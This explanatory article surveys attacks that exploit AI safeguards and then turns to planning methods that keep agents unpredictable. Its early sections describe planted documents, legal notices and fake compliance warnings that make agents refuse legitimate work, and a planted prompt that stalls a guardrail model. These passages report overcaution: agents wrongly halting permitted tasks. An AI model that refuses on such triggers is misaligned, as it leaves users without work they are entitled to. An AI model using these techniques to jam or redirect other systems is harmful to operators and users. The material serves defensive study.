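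People who defend computer networks are especially likely to be affected by this because they have to describe attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from an authorised cyber defence competition. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a legitimate request if it contained offensive security terms. Telling the models that the work was authorised made refusals more frequent.

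### How often planted text stops legitimate work

Researchers had studied deliberate false refusals before anyone used the Claude string this way. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers could block a user's legitimate requests by using adversarial prompts or tampering with a model's additional training. A user could find and remove the adversarial text by inspecting the software and settings on their computer.

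*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes an outside attack on systems that search a collection of documents before answering a question. For each targeted question, the researchers added one text to a collection of millions. The text began with a copy of the question, so that the search would find it, followed by a request for dangerous instructions. The table gives the share of targeted questions that the models then refused to answer, for three standard question sets.

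| Model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 97.1% | 68.7% | 58.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.7% | 68.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 25.4% | 24.6% |
| Vicuna-33B | 64.7% | 32.5% | 25.7% |

Suo and colleagues first excluded questions that the system couldn't answer anyway. All these models are now old, and the question sets are too different for an overall success rate to mean much.

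Newer models that act as agents are vulnerable too. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) tested texts that a website might display to halt harmful agents, and measured their effect on harmless ones. An agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 78.66% of 250 legitimate web tasks, but only 1.60% when the second page it visited carried a legal notice against automated access. Some of that drop may be due to confusion rather than refusal, because a machine-generated string that hardly ever stopped harmful agents also reduced success to 48.39%. Even so, a stern notice may be enough for a site owner to keep out agents like this one, without a secret or documented string.

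Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, measured how instructions to be careful affect such attacks. He took 51 office tasks that an agent should complete and added a false "urgent compliance hold", labeled as unverified and from an outside source, to a document or record the agent would read. In one condition, he also instructed the agent to stop and report to the user if it found any sign of risk. The table shows how often an agent completed the original task but failed the version with the notice.

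| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

Of the models tested, Gemini stopped least often under ordinary instructions and most often under cautious ones, though it completed 96% of the original tasks in both conditions. The figures for GPT-5.4 understate the change, because the cautious instructions also made it fail more of the original tasks. On the tasks it could complete, the false notice stopped it about 31% of the time under ordinary instructions and 58% under cautious ones. Xiao ran each task once and used GPT-5.4 to grade the final responses, so small differences may not be reliable.

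The cautious instruction tells an agent to stop at any warning, which makes its response easy to predict. An attacker who knows or guesses the instruction can write a warning to trigger it. The warning's wording may affect the agent more than the facts it describes. In seven tasks, Xiao described the same legal hold either in capital letters with words such as "forbidden" or as plain facts about a court case. DeepSeek stopped in all seven tasks with the first version and in none with the second. The other two models also stopped more often with the first version, but those differences could be due to chance, and DeepSeek showed no difference in a separate set of publishing tasks.

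### When the agent can always refuse

A language model can nearly always refuse, whereas a humanoid robot may reach a posture from which its safety filter can find no adequate command, and a car may be too close to an obstacle to stop. The model can therefore follow a rule such as "never help anyone build a weapon" in every situation, and its designers don't have to work out which earlier choices might leave it without a safe option. But a model that refuses everything also follows this rule, so users can't conclude from the model's compliance that it will do its job.

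Whether a refusal is safe depends on what happens next. When a chatbot declines to explain how to build a bomb, the person asking goes without an answer. But if a malware scanner declines to read a file and the surrounding software installs it anyway, the attacker succeeds without having to deceive the model about the file. Stopping partway through a task can also do damage. For example, an AI travel agent that cancels a customer's old flight and then refuses to continue leaves him without a ticket.

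An agent may also continue a task after refusing one action. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Johann Rehberger found in August 2026 that a coding agent's expected refusal of one option could lead it to another an attacker had prepared.

### What the remedies give up

Filtering worked well against the test string because it was always the same, so software could easily replace it before Claude read the text. No filter can list every passage about weapons that might trigger a refusal, and a broad one would delete material that people have good reason to analyse. Cohen considers an attempt to manipulate the scanner a warning sign in itself, so deleting planted text from a suspicious file also destroys evidence.

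Resetting the conversation ends a series of refusals, but the agent loses what it learned in that conversation. Removing only the part that caused the refusal keeps more, but the software has to be able to identify that part. With either method, the refusals start again if the application fetches the page that triggered them.

Cohen and Olejnik both recommend treating a refused check as unfinished and sending the file to ordinary analysis software or a person. This closes the gap the malware authors wanted to use, but it takes work. If a company scans 10,000 packages a day and its model refuses to analyse one legitimate package in 1,000, its staff have ten extra packages to review each day. An attacker who uploads 500 harmless packages with weapons text at the top raises that to 510. The company could automatically reject every package the model refuses to analyse, but then anyone able to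 slip a comment containing weapons text into a legitimate package could get it rejected.

Operators also have to notice that a refusal has occurred. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a refusal arrives as a technically successful response, so monitoring that looks only for errors will miss it. Refusals now come with a category, such as cyber harm, and Anthropic advises developers to retry the request on another Claude model, which keeps the service running if that model accepts it. But if the other model is weaker, an attacker who can trigger the first refusal can choose to have the weaker model inspect his file.

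An agent can also check whether a warning is true before obeying it. Xiao told agents to compare warnings with official records and the document itself, and labelled each source by how far the agent should trust it. In 15 document tasks with false warnings, this raised completion from 13% under cautious instructions to 100% for Gemini, from 27% to 100% for DeepSeek and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. The checks only work if an attacker can't change the records. When Xiao altered the official records as well, the agents stopped in at least 93% of the tasks, which was the correct response to those records. Xiao also tested whether the agents still protected confidential information. In the publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 disclosed it in three of seven cases with the checks and in two of seven without them. The other models disclosed it less often with the checks. Seven cases are too few to show whether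 checking makes leaks more likely.

Adding another AI model as a guardrail to check the agent's work gives an attacker another component to stall. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes planted text that causes such a guardrail to reason at length, delaying its answer by a factor of up to 148. The operator has to decide in advance what the agent does if no answer arrives, because the attacker bypasses the guardrail if the agent continues and stops the agent if it waits.

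A company can also keep its safeguards secret, which makes it harder to trigger them on purpose. Anthropic tried this for some requests when it released its Fable 5 model in June 2026. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because outsiders can probe them. It said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release the model sooner. But users couldn't see when a hidden safeguard had affected their request. Anthropic apologised, called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and began to show users each time it passed a flagged request to another model.

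## Planning to stay hard to predict under a known task

Anthropic tried to make some of its safeguards harder to exploit by hiding them. An agent can also leave its task and rules public and choose among its remaining options so that observers learn as little as possible about its next move. This works better when there are many ways to do the task and the agent avoids situations where only one is left.

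### A corridor and a hall

A guard has to carry cash from one end of a building to the other, and everyone knows it. He starts in front of two doors. One opens onto a corridor with one route, which takes 10 minutes. The other opens onto a hall with four routes, which take 12 minutes each.

If he chooses evenly at each step, he takes the corridor half the time and each route through the hall an eighth of the time. The entropy of his path is ½ × 1 + 4 × ⅛ × 3 = 2 bits. If he takes the corridor one time in five, all five routes are equally likely and the entropy is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, the maximum for five routes.

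To find the best probability p of taking the corridor, write the entropy as

h(p) + 2(1 − p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The first term is the uncertainty about the door. The second is the 2 bits of uncertainty in the hall, which the guard adds only if he goes there. The slope of the sum is log₂((1 − p)/p) − 2, which is zero when 1 − p is four times p. He should therefore choose each door with probability proportional to the number of routes behind it.

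| Chance of taking the corridor | Average time (min) | Path entropy (bits) | Best guess before he picks a door | Best guess after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | certain | certain |
| 1/2 | 11 | 2.00 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1/5 | 11.6 | 2.32 | 20% | 40% |
| 0 | 12 | 2.00 | 25% | 25% |

The best plan depends on when the adversary has to commit. If a robber must set his ambush before the guard arrives, the guard does best by taking the corridor one time in five. If the robber can see which door the guard opens and then run to the right spot, the guard does best by never taking the corridor, because randomising can't help him once he is in it. Path entropy doesn't reflect this, since it is 2 bits both for a guard who chooses evenly and for one who always avoids the corridor.

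### Computing the least predictable plan

Real tasks have too many routes to count by hand. Savas and colleagues' method for planning unpredictable routes finds the best probabilities for a whole map at once. It uses a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states in which the agent's chosen action determines how likely each next state is. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

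They write the task in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. One such task is "always avoid red squares, and eventually reach the green square and stay there." To handle tasks with several stages, they add the agent's progress to its state, so the same square counts as one state before the agent visits a checkpoint and another afterwards. The agent then completes the task by reaching a certain set of states and staying in it.

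The entropy of the path is the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits to the state times the uncertainty about the next move from that state. The guard who takes the corridor one time in five stands at the doors once, with 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and in the hall 0.8 times on average, with 2 bits of uncertainty per visit. The entropy of the guard's path is therefore 0.72 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.32 bits.

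Savas and colleagues solve for the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. Dividing this number by the expected visits to the state gives the probability of taking that action there. The agent must leave each state as often as it enters it, apart from the start and the end, and its chance of reaching the target states must be at least as high as the task requires. These conditions are linear and the problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall, and a computer can find it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

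#### Why the maximum can be unbounded

Some tasks have no least predictable policy. Suppose an agent can wait in a room for any number of steps, and leaves at each step with probability δ. It stays for 1/δ steps on average, so the entropy of its path is h(δ)/δ. That is 2 bits if δ is 1/2, 4.7 bits if δ is 1/10 and 8.1 bits if δ is 1/100. The entropy keeps growing as δ shrinks, but if δ is zero, the agent never leaves and the entropy is zero.

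This extra entropy does little to stop an observer from predicting the next action. At δ = 1/100, the agent hides when it will leave, but an observer who always predicts that it will wait is right 99% of the time. Savas and colleagues address this by limiting the expected time the agent may take, which also suits an agent that has a job to finish.

#### What a stricter task gives away

The first example is a robot that moves on a grid and sometimes slips sideways. It needs at least 14 steps on average to reach its target, and with that limit it follows only the shortest paths. With a limit of 60 steps, it uses many different routes and still completes the task with certainty.

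The second example keeps the time limit at 33 steps and makes the task stricter. At first the robot only has to reach the target and avoid the red squares. Then it also has to visit one checkpoint on the way, then two in order, and finally four. The observer, who knows the task and the exact probabilities, asks yes-or-no questions about each step and needs fewer of them with every added checkpoint. The drop is largest when the third checkpoint is added, because the robot then has to follow an S-shaped route and has hardly any time for detours.

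An agent can also become harder to predict by doing its task less reliably. In a randomly generated world with 200 states, the best possible policy reached the target and avoided the unsafe states with probability 0.75. When Savas and colleagues accepted a lower probability, the agent's path became less predictable. At a probability of 0.5, an observer needed about twice as many questions to determine the path as with an older method of randomising. But an agent that fails more often may do so by entering an unsafe state, which others rely on it to avoid.

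### Tasks that never end

A patrol robot has no last step, and its total entropy usually grows without limit. Chen, Li and Yin (2022), in *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, therefore maximise the long-run average entropy per step. They point out that a policy with the greatest total entropy may randomise only until it reaches its final routine, which can be completely predictable. In their first test, an observer needed no questions to follow such a robot once it had settled into its routine, but needed 2.56 questions per step to follow a robot with the greatest entropy per step.

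That robot had to visit certain squares repeatedly in a building whose regions were connected by one-way passages. It could have stayed in one region, but the best policy took it to a pair of connected regions, where it had more room. It chose among its actions with equal probability only in the middle of a region. Near the walls, some moves lead to squares with fewer ways onward, so an even choice there has the same fault as the guard's even choice between the doors.

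In the second test, a robot collected data at one type of station and had to upload it at another type within a time limit. The table shows the results for one region. The last column gives the entropy as the equivalent number of equally likely moves.

| Steps allowed between stations | Entropy per step (bits) | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
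| 5 | 0.86 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 1.18 | 2.3 |

With a limit of one step, the robot has to shuttle between neighbouring stations, so anyone who knows the task can predict every move. Raising the limit to two steps adds half a bit of unpredictability, while raising it from seven to eight adds only 0.02 bits. A small amount of extra time therefore gives the robot most of the unpredictability it can have under a deadline.

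The time limit can also matter more than the floor plan. The building had an outer region where the robot could move freely, and with a limit of seven steps it was harder to predict there than in the region in the table (1.07 bits against 0.92). When Chen and colleagues set the limit at three steps in the outer region and five in the other, the robot was harder to predict in the other region, even though it had less freedom of movement there. This was because only the stations in one corner of the outer region were close enough together to meet the three-step limit.

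### When the adversary can move too

So far the observer has only watched. If the robber has an accomplice who can lock three of the hall's four routes once the guard is inside, the guard's path is as predictable in the hall as in the corridor. If the accomplice can lock only two, the guard should plan as if the hall had two routes. He can then reach a maximum path entropy of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits by taking the corridor one time in three.

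Savas and colleagues leave such adversaries to future work, but their method can be combined with the backward calculation that found the states from which an adversary could trap the king-move robot. The planner adds a rule that the agent must never enter a state from which the adversary can trap it, then maximises entropy over the remaining routes. If the rule excludes the fast routes, the agent arrives later.

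Some adversaries have a strong reason to try this. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a contest in which two four-legged robots race to a line, and a robot loses immediately if it falls or leaves the field. A robot can therefore also win by manoeuvring its opponent into breaking a safety limit.

Entropy also treats every correct prediction as equally harmful, although an adversary usually gains more from predicting the agent correctly in some places than in others. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) assumes an observer who only tries to infer the agent's goal. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) assumes an observer who can intervene, and one of its planning objectives minimises the most harm that observer can expect to inflict.

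Suppose an ambush on the guard does ten times as much harm in the corridor as on a route through the hall, because nobody would hear him call for help. If the robber has to choose his spot in advance, the guard should take the corridor about one time in 41, which makes every spot equally attractive to the robber. If an ambush in the hall counts as a loss of 1, the guard's expected loss is then 0.244. It would be 0.25 if he never took the corridor, and 2 under the policy with the greatest entropy, which takes the corridor one time in five.

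#### A smaller safe zone

Machines that move continuously face the same choice when they decide how close to get to their limits. In *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games*, Athanasopoulos, Laverty and colleagues (2026) study a defender who picks a safe zone for a machine and an attacker who sees the zone before deciding how to use a limited budget of disturbances. The researchers calculate how far inside the zone the machine is guaranteed to remain after its next step. A negative result shows how far the boundary would have to move outwards.

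Suppose a floating platform's distance from its mooring grows by a fifth every minute. Its engine can move it by up to 1 metre a minute in either direction, and an attacker can push it by up to 0.4 metres. If the safe zone extends 3 metres from the mooring, a platform at the edge drifts to 3.6 metres, pulls itself back to 2.6 at full power, and may be at 3.0 again after the attacker's push. It has nothing to spare, so everyone knows it will use full power. If the zone extends only 2 metres, a platform at the edge that uses full power ends the minute at 1.8 metres at most. It has 0.2 metres to spare, so it can pull itself back by anything from 0.8 to 1 metre and stay in the zone.

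The smaller zone also helps if the attacker can push farther than assumed. If he can push by 0.5 metres, a platform at the edge of the larger zone may end up at 3.1, outside the zone, while one at the edge of the smaller zone still has 0.1 metres to spare. However, the smaller zone gives the platform a third less room.

The defender must choose one zone before he knows which attack will follow. Athanasopoulos and colleagues show that designing the best zone for each type of attack separately can make the defender look safer than he is, because a zone that is good against one attack may be poor against another. Their method covers all the attacks the budget allows and finds the best single zone by solving a limited number of linear optimisation problems.

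### The measured price of staying hidden

Hu, Jin and Yang (2026), in *The Price of Covertness*, quantify what an agent gives up. They simulated an underwater vehicle that has to cross a current it knows only roughly, past sensors that listen for it. Whenever it misjudges the current, it has to correct its course, which makes it easier to detect. They measure leakage as the evidence of the vehicle's presence that the sensors are expected to collect.

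The fastest crossing took 7.02 units of time. Keeping the leakage below 2 added 0.88 units, or 12.5%. In a related comparison, one vehicle planned as if it would learn nothing about the current on the way, and took an almost direct route. The other made a detour through a whirlpool, where it could measure the current well, and then needed fewer corrections near the sensor. The detour made its journey 21% longer and cut the leakage by 39%, from 2.96 to 1.80. At these levels of leakage, the evidence typically multiplies the odds that a vehicle is there by about 19 for the first vehicle and about 6 for the second.

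The detour brought almost no benefit when the sensor stood near the start, because it came too late. An agent that wants to keep its options open near a dangerous place has to give up some efficiency beforehand, just as the braking car would have had to slow down before the obstacle appeared.

These figures come from a single simulated current with chosen sensor positions, and they concern whether the vehicle is present, so we can't use them to estimate what a taxi or a trading program would have to give up to hide its next action. They do show that a moderate delay can greatly reduce what an observer learns, even when the agent can't avoid the observer completely.

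### Publishing the odds or publishing the choice

The sensors' owner can also gain by being unpredictable. With two possible sites, he can split his equipment between them or put all of it at one site, chosen at random. Hu and colleagues found that the best fixed split guaranteed a leakage of 1.79, while the best random choice, with odds of 53 to 47, guaranteed 2.40, about 34% more. They assume that the vehicle knows the odds but not the outcome of the draw, so the owner can announce the odds without lowering this guarantee.

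Whether committing first hurts depends on what the probabilities represent. *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (Krishna, Latha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be retold with two servers. An operator controls half of the jobs and wants to spread the load evenly, while an adversary controls the other half and wants to concentrate it. If the operator can respond to the adversary's split, he can always balance the load, for an entropy of 1 bit. If he has to commit first, the best he can do is split his half evenly. The adversary then sends all his jobs to one server, which leaves a split of three quarters to one quarter and an entropy of 0.81 bits.

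In this version, a probability of one half means that half the jobs go each way, so announcing it reveals exactly what will happen. Krishna and colleagues also analyse versions in which each player draws one complete plan at random and carries it out. In those versions, a player who announces his odds first does as well as one who announces them second.

#### Does it help an attacker to know that a model is defended?

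Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the disadvantage of revealing a choice, using image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture with changes too small for people to notice. In the attacks they studied, the attacker can't examine the target model, so he prepares the picture on a substitute model of his own and hopes it will fool the target too.

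The defender chooses between an ordinary model and a defended one, which is built to withstand such pictures but is less accurate on normal ones. The attacker chooses which kind of substitute to use. In tests of nine attacks on 181 models, with two standard image collections, attackers generally did better when their substitute matched the target. The table gives the share of pictures from ImageNet, the larger collection, that the target misclassified under one attack, VNI-FGSM.

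| Attacker's substitute | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender always uses a defended model, the attacker will use a defended substitute and cause an error rate of 36.41%. An ordinary model would do slightly better against that substitute, but if the defender always used one, the attacker would switch substitutes and raise the error rate to 58.16%. The defender's best plan is to use an ordinary model 21.53% of the time without disclosing which kind he is using. The error rate is then 36.07% against either substitute. Fenaux and colleagues compare this with a defender who must disclose which kind of model he uses. He will choose the defended one, and his error rate will be 0.34 percentage points higher than if he could keep the choice secret.

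They repeated the comparison for every attack on both image collections. In 11 of the 18 cases, disclosure increased the error rate by 0.02 to 1.04 points. In the other seven it made no difference. The same VNI-FGSM attack on the smaller collection, CIFAR-10, shows why. The defender did better with a defended model whatever the attacker did, so the attacker could infer that choice from the defender's preferences without being told.

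When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure gave it a 0.18-point advantage on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10. These small effects are averages over particular collections of models, so a different collection might well change which cases show an advantage. The study is good evidence that just knowing whether a model is defended can help an attacker, but that in this setting it usually doesn't help much.

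The comparison also makes disclosure look worse than it has to be, because Fenaux and colleagues allow the open defender to announce only a single fixed choice. If he could announce that he uses an ordinary model 21.53% of the time and chooses at random again for each picture, the attacker would still cause 36.07% errors with either substitute. The defender would then lose nothing by disclosing, just like the owner of the sensors.

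### What an outsider can still verify

An agent can make itself less predictable by keeping a larger margin, randomising the point at which it reacts, or hiding its state. Other people also rely on the verified property, so it matters whether they can still check it.

A larger margin leaves the original proof intact, because the agent still takes only admissible actions. The agent's maker can therefore publish the safety filter and its proof and keep the planner secret. Keeping the margin secret helps too, because a published margin is another rule with its own edge, like the setting of a barrier filter. Suppose the platform's published limit is 3 metres but it privately turns back at 2. At 2 metres, an observer who knows only the published limit has to allow for any engine command from pushing 0.2 metres outwards to pulling back 1 metre. If he knew the private limit, he could narrow this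 to a range one sixth as wide, a difference of about 2.6 bits.

The platform could also draw its turning point at random each day, from between 1.5 and 2.5 metres. An outsider can check that every distance in this range is safe, and then doesn't need to know the day's draw. He can't easily tell whether the draws are random, but only the operator needs them to be. The platform has to draw a new point often, because someone who sees it turn back can infer that day's turning point, much as the furniture-carrying robots inferred each other's obstacles.

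This works only if every possible draw keeps the property. With Soni and Fox's car that sometimes refuses to yield, an outsider could verify only how rarely it hits people. Confirming by observation, at 95% confidence, that this happens in fewer than one in 200,000 encounters would require watching about 600,000 encounters without a collision. A proof could also cover the odds, but a limit on how often the car hits people is a weaker guarantee than a property that always holds.

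Hiding an agent's state doesn't affect a proof that covers every state, because people can check the proof without knowing the agent's current state. But it does prevent outsiders from checking afterwards whether the agent followed the rule in a particular case. If Hyperliquid hid its traders' positions, rivals could no longer see the liquidation prices, but traders also couldn't confirm that the exchange had followed its rule unless it supplied a cryptographic proof for each liquidation. Hiding the state wouldn't work for aircraft, because a collision avoidance system has to know where the other aircraft are.
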